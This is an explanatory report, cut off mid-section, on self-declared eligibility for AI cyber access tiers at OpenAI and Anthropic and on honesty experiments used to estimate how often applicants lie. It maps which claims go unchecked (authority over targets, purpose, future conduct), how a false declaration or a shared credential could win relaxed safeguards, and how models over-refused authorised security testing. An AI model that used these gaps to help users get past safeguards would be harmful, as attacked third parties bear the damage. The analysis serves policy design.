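# Self-declared eligibility and trust-based access tiers for AI capabilities

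## What an access tier is and what it asks users to declare

An access tier is a level of AI capability, or of relaxed safeguards, that a provider opens only to users who meet stated conditions. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse risky requests and the automatic filters that block them. OpenAI and Anthropic run tiers for security professionals, and researchers have proposed them for biologists. An adults-only feature is also a tier, with age as its condition. The easiest way for a provider to learn who meets its conditions is to ask users and believe their answers.

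Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a freelance penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and explain how she did it, finds a flaw in a client's web application. She asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help confirm that an attacker could exploit it, and a filter blocks the request. Confirming an exploit is dual-use work, meaning that its methods can be used for both defence and attack. Anthropic blocked the riskier kinds of dual-use work by default but let defensive users apply for an exception. The tester is given a link to a short web form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, for people who believe that the filters have blocked legitimate work. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) reported a real block of this kind, with a link to the same programme, after asking how a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stole login tokens.

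Suppose an applicant writes on the form that she tests systems for a living, that a client hired her to test its systems, and that she will attack no others. Each statement is an eligibility claim, a claim that she meets one specific requirement for access. If Anthropic accepts the statement without independent evidence, it is a declaration, or self-attestation. Verification means checking the claim against evidence she does not control, such as a company register or a call to the client on a number the reviewer looked up. A contract she uploads is weaker evidence, because she could have written it.

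The gatekeeper is whoever decides on the application, which may be the provider, a cloud platform, a reseller or a hired checker. Gatekeepers can err by admitting someone who does not meet the conditions or who intends misuse (a false acceptance), or by turning away someone who qualifies (a false refusal). False acceptances often result from a misdeclaration, which is a false statement made to gain access.

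These definitions depend on how well the written conditions match the danger. By late 2026 the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reserved the penetration-testing tier for organisations, so the freelancer could apply only for a more defensive tier, and work for clients needed separate approval. Rejecting her for the higher tier would not be a false refusal, even if she is honest, because she doesn't meet a condition. If she gets in by claiming that her one-woman business is a larger firm, that is a false acceptance, even though no attacker has gained access. Anyone counting a gate's errors therefore has to say whether they are counting misapplied conditions or misjudgments about who is dangerous.

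### Kinds of eligibility claim

Applicants make eight kinds of claim. The last column of the table lists who, apart from the applicant, could know whether each claim is true.

| Kind of claim | What the tester might state | Fact or intention | Who else could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | I am the person named on this account | Existing fact | The authority that issued her ID |
| Affiliation | I own, or work for, this company | Existing fact | The company register, the employer |
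| Professional role | I test security for a living | Existing fact | Certifying bodies, past clients |
| Age | I am over 18 | Existing fact | The authority that issued her ID |
| Location | I am in a country that the provider serves | Existing fact, though it can change | Network operators, in part |
| Authority over the target | The owner of this system agreed to my test | Existing fact, with a scope and an end date | The owner |
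| Purpose | I want the client to be able to fix the flaw | Present intention | Nobody directly |
| Future conduct | I will stay in scope and share my access with no one | Intention about later acts | Nobody yet |

What a gatekeeper can hope to check changes between the sixth row and the seventh. Someone else usually has a record of a fact that already exists, and the gatekeeper's difficulty is getting to that record. An applicant's purpose leaves no such record, and a promise about future conduct is not yet true or false when she makes it, so the gatekeeper can only watch what she does afterwards and withdraw access if she breaks the promise.

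OpenAI's cyber abuse policy counts dual-use activity as abuse when someone carries it out with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. The commands may be the same whether the activity is permitted or forbidden. The system's owner can confirm authorisation, but no third party can confirm the user's intent. Similarly, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows for checks of a firm's details against registration or tax records, but the applicant supplies the account of what the firm intends to do. In biology, *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, lists the difficulty of verifying intent, "not just identity", among the obstacles to tiered access.

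Authority over a target is harder to confirm than the other facts users declare, because it depends on a third person's consent, and that consent may be limited in scope and time. A client may have agreed to tests of one server during one week. A gatekeeper who confirms the contract in March knows little about whether the tester may test that server in May, or another server at all.

Verifying facts about users does not verify their intentions. A certified tester with a real employer and a signed contract can still use the tool to attack a former employer. Verification does identify someone to hold responsible, and it probably makes applicants more trustworthy on average, since an attacker has to find or forge the papers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators sort AI systems into access tiers, and that a system its developer declares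 to be educational should still be placed in the higher tier if its capability calls for it. Under their proposal, a declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it. Applied to users, this rule would forbid security programmes from loosening safeguards partly on the basis of a described use, as they now do.

### Three pressures on a declaration

Applicants have an incentive to make false declarations, because lying takes almost no effort and the reward is a more capable or more obliging model. Unless someone might later check the declaration against the facts, only the applicant's honesty prevents a false one. Strict conditions tempt harmless people to lie, as well as attackers. For example, a freelancer who cannot apply as an individual has a reason to describe herself as a firm, and she may feel justified in doing so.

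Providers have a financial reason to approve applicants because they sell usage, and Anthropic's programme is open only to paying customers. Resellers and cloud platforms have an even more direct interest in the sale. Wrongly refusing a customer annoys them the same day, while the harm from wrongly approving one falls largely on strangers whose systems are attacked, often long afterwards and with no visible link to the form. The risk of scandal and legal liability gives providers a reason to be careful. OpenAI rightly tells customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access, but it still earns money when it approves them.

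Even a user with no special tier can type a justification into a conversation with the model, for instance that she has written permission to test the system. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid needless refusals. The justification makes the request resemble one from a legitimate professional, and the model usually has only the text to judge by, since it cannot contact the client to check. An unchecked statement can therefore influence both the decision to grant access and the model's response. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, but on its own this rule applies only to users who disclose that intent.

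### Why providers use tiers at all

Declarations are fragile, but a single rule for everyone also has a problem, because the text of a request often does not show its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A developer about to patch the code and an attacker who has copied it would type the same words. A provider that applies one rule to both must either hamper the developer by refusing or help the attacker by answering. Information about the user from outside the conversation is one of the few things that could distinguish them.

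Refusing both has already caused problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions. Penetration testers are affected most, because their job includes proving that an exploit works. OpenAI acknowledged that its models could still refuse to help with authorised testing after a user had joined its trusted-access programme.

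Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the broader idea of shaping who gets an advanced capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It can mean giving low-risk tools to as many defenders as possible, providing riskier ones under controls, or reserving the most dangerous for a select few. The argument for it is that restrictions constrain law-abiding people most. A capable attacker can use an openly downloadable model slightly behind the best, steal a better one, or build one, while defenders who wait for permission fall behind. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, so defenders should have the strongest tools first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on export controls for advanced AI, applies the argument to states, saying that the capabilities that justify restriction are also the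 ones allied defenders need.

Tiers also benefit the provider. Toh and Jain stress that whoever hosts a model can monitor its use, slow it down or revoke access, but loses these controls over any copy a user has downloaded. In a hosted tier, the provider can cut off an identified user.

A serious objection to access tiers is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and proposes objective criteria instead, such as strong identity checks. Those criteria are easier to apply evenly than a reviewer's hunch, but an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, which is where the risk lies. Objective criteria also tend to favour people with paperwork, so a registered company passes more easily than a lone volunteer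 who maintains widely used software.

Failures of screening are more serious when an access tier offers a model that refuses less, because an impostor who gets in has a more useful tool than the public does. *BioTIER* lists credential sharing and spoofing among the risks, and either could give the wrong person access even if the application contained no false statements. Privacy suffers too, since monitoring requires records. The April 2026 form excluded organisations whose agreements kept Anthropic from retaining their data, and a security firm may have good reasons for such an agreement. Relying on a foreign company's approval also makes governments dependent on that company. *Sovereign by necessity?* holds that allied defenders need independent control of these capabilities as well as access, and the company's approval list gives them only access.

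Access tiers are easiest to justify where legitimate and harmful requests look alike and refusing everyone visibly hurts defenders, as in much of security work. They still need an eligibility check that sorts people better than chance, because a tier that admitted attackers as readily as defenders would only weaken safeguards and make users wait for access.

### From application forms to identity checks

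Early access restrictions relied on application forms. In 2020 OpenAI limited its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, to approved customers and use cases. Flowrite, an approved start-up, recalled a fairly simple form that basically asked only about the intended use. Before a customer's product went live, OpenAI conducted a further review, asking who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries, crediting progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Meta also took applications for LLaMA, its family of language models, but it gave successful applicants the weights themselves, the numerical parameters with which anyone can run and alter a model without its maker's help. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, promised case-by-case approval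 for researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence. On 3 March, about a week after requests opened, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported.

A Meta spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. The leak could have come from an applicant who lied to get in or a genuine researcher who passed the files on, and better vetting would have stopped only the liar. Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations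 for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models, with a limit of one organisation per ID every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules, IT Brew (2025) reported. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and warned of a false sense of security. The check shifted the focus from purpose, the main subject of the 2020 form, to identity. OpenAI's security programme now also lists hardware security keys among the eligibility items for individuals, alongside the identity check. A hardware key is a form of binding, which ties a verified claim to the person, account or device that uses the access, making that access hard to lend or steal.

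## Listing what current programmes take on trust

Anyone designing or judging an access tier can start by listing every claim an applicant makes and asking how a false one would be detected. It might contradict a record the applicant does not control, or a reviewer might notice something odd in her documents. If neither would happen, the gatekeeper is relying on her honesty for that claim. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough of their security programmes' rules to make such a list possible, although both had rewritten those rules several times that year.

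### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and by June it had three levels. Every customer could use GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attacks such as penetration tests. On 10 August the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). They are named after the wider security programme OpenAI launched in May.

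Blue is for defensive work, such as triaging vulnerabilities and checking that a patch works. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and it gives access to the specialised cyber models, though GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. GPT-6 Sol refuses less when an approved Blue user switches Daybreak on, but OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so whatever they can prove about themselves, they cannot get reduced refusals on the newest models, apart from a few exceptions that OpenAI mentions.

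OpenAI has also demanded more account security from individuals. From 1 June it required users of its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* (2026) reported. It then also required a hardware key, a small physical device needed to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October. New applicants must now have a paid plan, the stricter login setting and a qualifying key before they can start the identity check. A company called Persona then checks their government ID, and OpenAI refuses anyone the check shows to be under 18.

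Some descriptions of these measures claim too much. Tapping a hardware key shows only that somebody holding it was present, but Yubico, which makes such keys, listed "Verifying human intent" among the benefits of requiring a tap. Biometric Update reported that the Persona check helps OpenAI determine whether an account belongs to a real user engaged in legitimate security work. A passport can help show that the user is real, but OpenAI relies heavily on what the applicant writes about her work to judge whether it is legitimate. In its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

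OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. An administrator submits a form, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and the work it wants to do. Persona then contacts the person named on the form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, which confirms details about the company. After that, OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether the organisation gets Blue, Red or both. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through one account system that the employer controls.

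Organisations also take on legal liability for their answers. The enterprise terms of August 2026 appear in English within the Telugu version of OpenAI's request form. Under those terms, the answers and attestations became part of the customer's contract, and the customer guaranteed that the answers were true "in all respects". A false answer, or a failure to report a change, counted as a material breach. If misuse of the access led outsiders to claim damages from OpenAI, the customer had to pay, without the usual cap on its liability. The employee who submitted the form stated only that the answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. Terms like these give an established company a reason to answer carefully, but an impostor behind a shell company has little to lose, and the terms don't help OpenAI discover false answers.

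### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic ran two programmes before it merged them. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it first gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities that it had not released to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic added 150 more in June, among them power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

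Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In July it still had a single level of access, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. On 6 October Anthropic combined the two programmes into one with three tiers, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported. All three tiers include Mythos models, and none loosens Anthropic's safeguards in other fields such as research biology.

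| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens | Approved users | Security controls the applicant attests to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | No default limit | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login, the same limit on API keys, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
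| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software uses to call the model, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Phishing-resistant login methods, such as hardware keys, do not give users a code that they could type into a fake website. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires such a login for Defense Access too and no longer allows that tier's customers to use API keys.

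Anthropic enforces part of this itself. In Claude Console, where developers manage their use of its models, a workspace with a Cyber Verification grant stays inactive until it meets the programme's requirements. Red Team and Specialized workspaces must have API keys turned off, which is stricter than the attestation, which only requires firms to replace keys every week. But no Console setting could show whether a firm ran background checks on its testers, and Anthropic does not ask for a document that would.

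Customers must also let Anthropic retain data from their use to look for misuse. An organisation with an existing exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. It also expects that people will review some of what its automatic filters flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, does not yet support that review, so only customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

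Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access, the top tier, in depth. The applicant must show that it has permission to test such systems and list the work that it cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power company does not by itself qualify an applicant. The Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Going by the June count, Anthropic had therefore admitted about 200 organisations before it published the tier's conditions.

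### What each claim rests on

The table below lists the eight kinds of claim from the previous section and a ninth, that the applicant's accounts and devices are secure. "Verified" and "declared" mean the same as before, and "reviewed" means the provider assesses material the applicant supplied. Providers rarely state in their published rules whether a person or a program does the reviewing, though joint reviews with the US government presumably involve people.

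| Claim | Daybreak Blue, individual | Daybreak, organisation | Defense Access, individual | Red Team Access, organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified by government ID | Verified by a business check | Verified by government ID, sometimes with a live selfie | Verified for the business and the person applying |
| Affiliation | No published condition | Signing authority declared; an administrator must submit | No published condition | Partly verified through the administrator's account and business details |
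| Professional role | Declared, then reviewed | Declared, then reviewed | Declared, then reviewed | Verified where a public register exists, otherwise reviewed |
| Age | Verified as 18 or over | No published condition | No published condition | No published condition |
| Location | Restricted by region; method not disclosed | Restricted by region; method not disclosed | No separate published condition | Reviewed, with the legal environment; method not disclosed |
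| Authority over the target | Declared | Declared | Declared | Declared |
| Purpose | Declared, then reviewed | Declared, then reviewed | Declared, then reviewed | Declared, then reviewed |
| Future conduct | Promised | Promised | Promised, then monitored | Promised, then monitored |
| Account and device security | Verified by hardware key | Partly verified, most strictly for GPT-6 Cyber | Unclear, since the attestation addresses organisations | Declared, except for settings that software enforces |

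Both companies verify who the applicant is, and they verify more about organisations than about individuals. Neither can verify purpose or future conduct in advance. The owner of a target system could confirm that the applicant has authority over it, but all four routes in the table take the applicant's word for this. Specialized Access is the only route for which Anthropic says applicants must show such authority, but the requirement refers to types of system, so the owner of a particular system may not have agreed.

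The "verified" entries are only as reliable as the checks behind them. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. Monitoring makes it somewhat safer to accept a user's promise about future conduct, because the provider may notice a breach and can then end the user's access. Once researchers had downloaded LLaMA's weights, Meta could not monitor their use or cut off access, and could rely only on their applications and the licence.

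### An independent researcher applies

Companies pay bug bounty hunters to report flaws in their products. A hunter who applies to OpenAI needs a paid plan and a hardware key, and then has to pass the ID check and describe her work. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID, a description of her security work, and possibly a live selfie. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic opened Defense Access to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Its help page does not list past reports among the things an individual has to provide, but Anthropic advises applicants there to make their bug bounty profiles public, because links that reviewers can open speed up the decision.

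At Anthropic, a passport can help an individual get fewer blocks on Mythos models, although Defense Access still stopped most multistage attacks in the company's own tests. At OpenAI, the same passport gets them fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but nothing extra on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic seems to trust its remaining filters to contain a dishonest individual, whereas OpenAI doesn't give individuals reduced safeguards on its newest models.

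Neither company's published rules require her to name the product she will test. Bug bounty schemes usually publish a list of the systems that outsiders may attack and the methods they may use. A gatekeeper who knew her target could compare it with that list in a few minutes, so this is one of the easiest missing checks to add. If she moves from a permitted product to one that its owner has excluded, verifying her identity won't reveal the switch. The provider would have to notice it from her requests, which may look the same in both cases.

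She also says that she will report what she finds, but nobody checks whether she sells it instead, or whether the work she described is the work she plans to do. The hardware key partly supports her promise not to share her access, though she could lend the key to a friend.

### A penetration-testing firm applies

A firm of twelve testers can apply for Red Team Access, for which Anthropic asks for better evidence. It accepts any one of several proofs in the firm's own name. The firm can show accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses security-testing companies, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also counts. Other organisations keep these records, so Anthropic can check them without relying on the firm. The records establish competence and standing, but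 a firm that also breaks into systems without permission could still find a real flaw and earn a CVE credit for it.

A smaller firm without any of these proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted statement of work, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past twelve months. Redaction protects the client's secrets, but if it also hides the client's name, the reviewer cannot ask the client whether the job took place and has only the applicant's word for it. A client reference is better evidence if the reviewer follows it up.

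On its own, Red Team Access covers only tests of the firm's own systems, which are a small part of a testing firm's work. For client work, the firm has to apply again, usually for a "managed service" in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only finished results. The firm describes how the service operates, names a security contact and gives the name and title of the company officer who signs off. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, but the evidence it lists for testing firms includes neither this confirmation nor proof of the clients' consent. The terms that firms accept presumably cover the point, since Anthropic permits only authorised testing in every case. Still, a false claim of authority would matter most from testing firms, because they routinely work on other people's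 systems.

OpenAI's rules are hard to interpret for the same firm. Approved customers may use Daybreak on systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation to test them. But the onboarding guide limits customers to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which describes a testing firm's business. OpenAI refers customers with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme. A firm could truthfully declare that its clients had authorised every test and still break the internal-use rule. OpenAI has published no procedure for distinguishing internal work from external services.

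Both companies let the firm's administrators decide which employees get access, and trust them to choose carefully. For Red Team Access, Anthropic allows administrators to add only members of the team named in the application. In-house and government teams give the team's name, its leader and an approximate headcount. Anthropic could not tell from those details whether a new user belongs to the team. But when a small company has Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plan, every user in the organisation gets the access automatically, including those who do no security work.

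Anthropic has also looked for ways to serve people without trusting them with the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk is much lower when users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch, and cannot give the model their own instructions. In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications to build such products within the programme, but by December it was accepting them at the Defense level if the builder allowed data retention. End customers then have to make fewer claims about themselves, because they cannot steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic still has to rely on the builder's description of the product and of how customers interact with it.

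### What the providers do not disclose

Neither company's published programme rules give the number of applications it has approved or refused, or the number of approved users it later caught lying. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how often a false declaration gets through. They also cannot tell how much human attention an application receives. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has been delaying Red Team Access decisions. Two days is long enough for a person to check a register or open a bug bounty profile, but outsiders cannot infer from the target that anyone does so.

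OpenAI keeps its criteria more private than Anthropic does. Its support staff will not explain the checks behind a failed verification. Biometric Update mentioned device health as one of the signals OpenAI considers, but OpenAI has not published how it weighs such signals against a passport or a job description. This secrecy makes it harder for impostors to rehearse the right answers, but it also means a rejected honest applicant may not learn which of her claims failed.

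In October Anthropic published general reasons for refusing an organisation, including the nature of its work, the laws of the country it operates in and the risk that someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to hand it over. Anthropic also said it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It did not say how it finds out who an organisation's customers are. Public contracts may identify some of them, but Anthropic probably has to ask the applicant about others, and the answer would be another self-declaration.

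Anthropic's rules do not specify which US agency helps to review Specialized Access, what information it receives or whether it can veto an applicant. Those details matter most to organisations outside the United States, whose access to the least restricted tier depends partly on a foreign government. The rules also do not specify whether Anthropic ever audits the security controls to which customers attest. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, but a firm that falsely claimed to have run background checks might never produce any such activity.

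## Estimating misdeclaration from experiments on honesty and pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how often approved users turn out to have lied, so outsiders have to start from other evidence to estimate misdeclaration. Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people can earn a little money by lying and nobody can catch them. A tester who declares that her client authorised the work is in a similar position if nobody asks the client.

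Like gatekeepers, experimenters usually cannot tell whether any one answer is true. But they can estimate how many people lied by asking about an event with known odds, such as a coin toss. If 75 of 100 people report the winning side, when only about 50 should have tossed it, then about 25 of the 50 losers lied, though the experimenter doesn't know which ones.

### The die-roll method

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number that came up. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited participants to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll. An honest group would report each payoff about one time in six. The 389 first-time participants reported the following payoffs:

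| Payoff reported (francs) | Share of participants | Share that chance predicts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% | −10.3 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% | −9.5 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% | −5.1 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% | −4.1 |
| 4 | 27.3% | 16.7% | +10.6 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% | +18.3 |

If everyone had been honest, payoffs of 4 and 5 should have made up a third of the reports, but they made up 62%. That surplus of about 29 points means at least 29% of participants probably lied, though luck with the dice could explain some of it. The true share could be higher, because some lies cancel out in the totals. If one person turns a 1 into a 3 and another turns a 3 into a 5, the number of 3s stays the same.

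The top row gives a second estimate. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a payoff of 0, so the 6.4% of participants who reported it had presumably rolled a 6. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so these participants represent a group six times as large. This implies that about 39% of participants would have told the truth even after the worst roll, and the other 61% would have lied.

A third calculation estimates the share, m, of people who claim the maximum whatever they roll. All of them report 5, and everyone else reports 5 only after rolling it, so m + (1 − m)/6 = 0.35, which gives m = 22%. This is an upper limit, because some of the surplus 5s may come from people who lie only after certain rolls.

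About two fifths of the participants therefore fall between the reliably honest and the outright profit-seekers. Some of them rolled badly and reported a 4, giving up a franc to make the lie less obvious. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these people wanted to keep seeing themselves as honest and not greedy. In a version without a die, 34 people chose their own payoff, and five took less than the maximum even though they had nothing to lie about. Some of the apparent honesty in the die-roll results may therefore be a reluctance to seem greedy.

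### How much people lie on average

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put every result on a scale where 0 means that a group earned what honest reporting would have earned and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The Zurich students in the experiment that launched the method earned 3.52 francs on average, against 2.50 for an honest group. That puts them at about 0.41 on the scale, so they lied more than is typical.

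A few large lies or many small ones can produce an average of 0.234, so the figure does not show what share of people lied. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig's *The Truth About Lies* (2019) also estimated the share of liars. It pooled 44,050 observations from more than 550 experiments, including two kinds of task that Abeler and colleagues had left out.

| Task | What a lie consists of | Estimated share who lied |
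|---|---|---|
| Die roll | Reporting a better roll | 52%, an upper limit |
| Message to another player | Recommending the option that pays the other player less | 51% |
| Self-marked number puzzles | Claiming puzzles one did not solve | 48% |
| Coin toss | Reporting the winning side after losing | 30% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. In some experiments everyone cheated as much as possible, and in others the participants claimed less than an honest group would have. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily, and correcting for it lowered the coin-toss figure further. Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists who scrutinise published research, argued that even coin-toss studies differ too much from one another for an average to be meaningful. Hertwig himself, in the Max Planck Institute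 for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, warned that anyone estimating dishonesty has to consider the situation and the temptation that people face. An application for an AI model is a new situation, and these averages don't show where in the range it would fall. The participants were also mostly students, with a median age of 24, and probably included few penetration testers.

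### Stakes, scrutiny and plausible lies

The experiments give a provider only weak grounds, within the range of payoffs they cover, to expect people to lie more when access is worth more to them. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs, the share of participants claiming the maximum did not rise. Across the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the average report by no more than 0.005 in either direction.

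However, in another synthesis, Gerlach and colleagues list reward size among the factors that affect dishonesty. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis covering 10,923 people who could cheat together, found more cheating when financial incentives were high. This meta-analysis may be the better comparison for a company's application, which several employees often prepare. In any case, responses to a 50-dollar reward are a poor guide to how tempted a criminal group would be to lie for access to an unrestricted model that it could use to extort a hospital.

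Scrutiny seems to matter more. Abeler and colleagues asked 288 students to draw a number from 1 to 10 and paid each student as many pounds as the number they reported. Some drew a numbered chip from an envelope in private. Others drew on a computer that recorded the number, then took their own payment from an envelope of coins and left without meeting anyone. The experimenters could later see that somebody at a particular desk had lied, but could not find out who had sat there. Students still overclaimed much less when the computer recorded the draw. Punishment cannot easily explain the difference, so Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be seen as honest as well as to be honest.

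Gerlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared die-roll and puzzle experiments. The share of liars was about 36 percentage points lower where researchers secretly tracked individuals, after adjusting for the type of task. This comparison is weaker evidence because the experiments differed in other ways. Most of the puzzle studies also led participants to believe that nobody was tracking them, so scrutiny could explain the gap only if many participants suspected they were being tracked.

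People also lie more readily when many others can truthfully make the same claim, because the lie is less suspicious. In another experiment by Abeler and colleagues, students drew a chip worth either 4 or 10 pounds. When 10% of the chips were worth 10 pounds, an estimated 39% of those who drew the lower amount claimed the higher one. When 60% of the chips were worth 10 pounds, the estimate rose to 67%.

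This result can help in choosing questions for an application form. Most applicants to a cybersecurity tier can truthfully say that they work in security, so someone who claims this falsely hardly stands out. Few have found a catalogued software vulnerability, and the chip experiment suggests that fewer unqualified people would falsely claim to have done so, even if nobody checked. However, requiring something so rare also excludes many qualified people.

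Practice may also change behaviour, though the evidence conflicts. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that among 111 people who took part in the Zurich experiment twice, the share reporting one of the top two payoffs rose from 52% to 77%. Abeler and colleagues found slightly more honest reporting in studies that asked for repeated reports. A second application for access is probably more like a return visit to the laboratory than like a series of coin tosses in one sitting, but 111 students is a small sample.

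### The signature at the top of the form

Many forms ask people to sign a statement that their answers are true. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman claimed that moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top made people more honest by making them think about honesty before answering. The paper reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer, whose customers had an incentive to understate how far they drove. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom. The change cost almost nothing, and several government agencies adopted it.

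In 2020 Kristal, Whillans and all five original authors reported six new experiments, with nearly 5,800 participants, in which signing first made no difference. They also released the insurance data. In August 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who run the Data Colada blog, published an analysis of it that they had done with an anonymous team. The number of miles driven was spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers would cluster around a typical distance. They concluded that someone had fabricated the data but did not establish who. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the same three researchers reported signs that someone had also altered data from one of the laboratory experiments.

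A related claim failed to replicate at about the same time. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before marking their own puzzles did not cheat, whereas students who recalled ten books did. Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by 25 laboratories in 2018. In their main analysis of 4,674 participants, those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference that chance could explain. In their 2019 review, Gerlach and colleagues still described the evidence for ethical reminders as seemingly unambiguous, citing the 2008 study.

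### Which oaths worked

These failures left open whether a promise of honesty helps at all, because most of the 2012 paper compared two places for a signature, and the Ten Commandments study tested a reminder that involved no commitment. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested the promise itself on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Ariely and Mazar were among its many co-authors, but the paper lists only Zickfeld as responsible for collecting and analysing the data.

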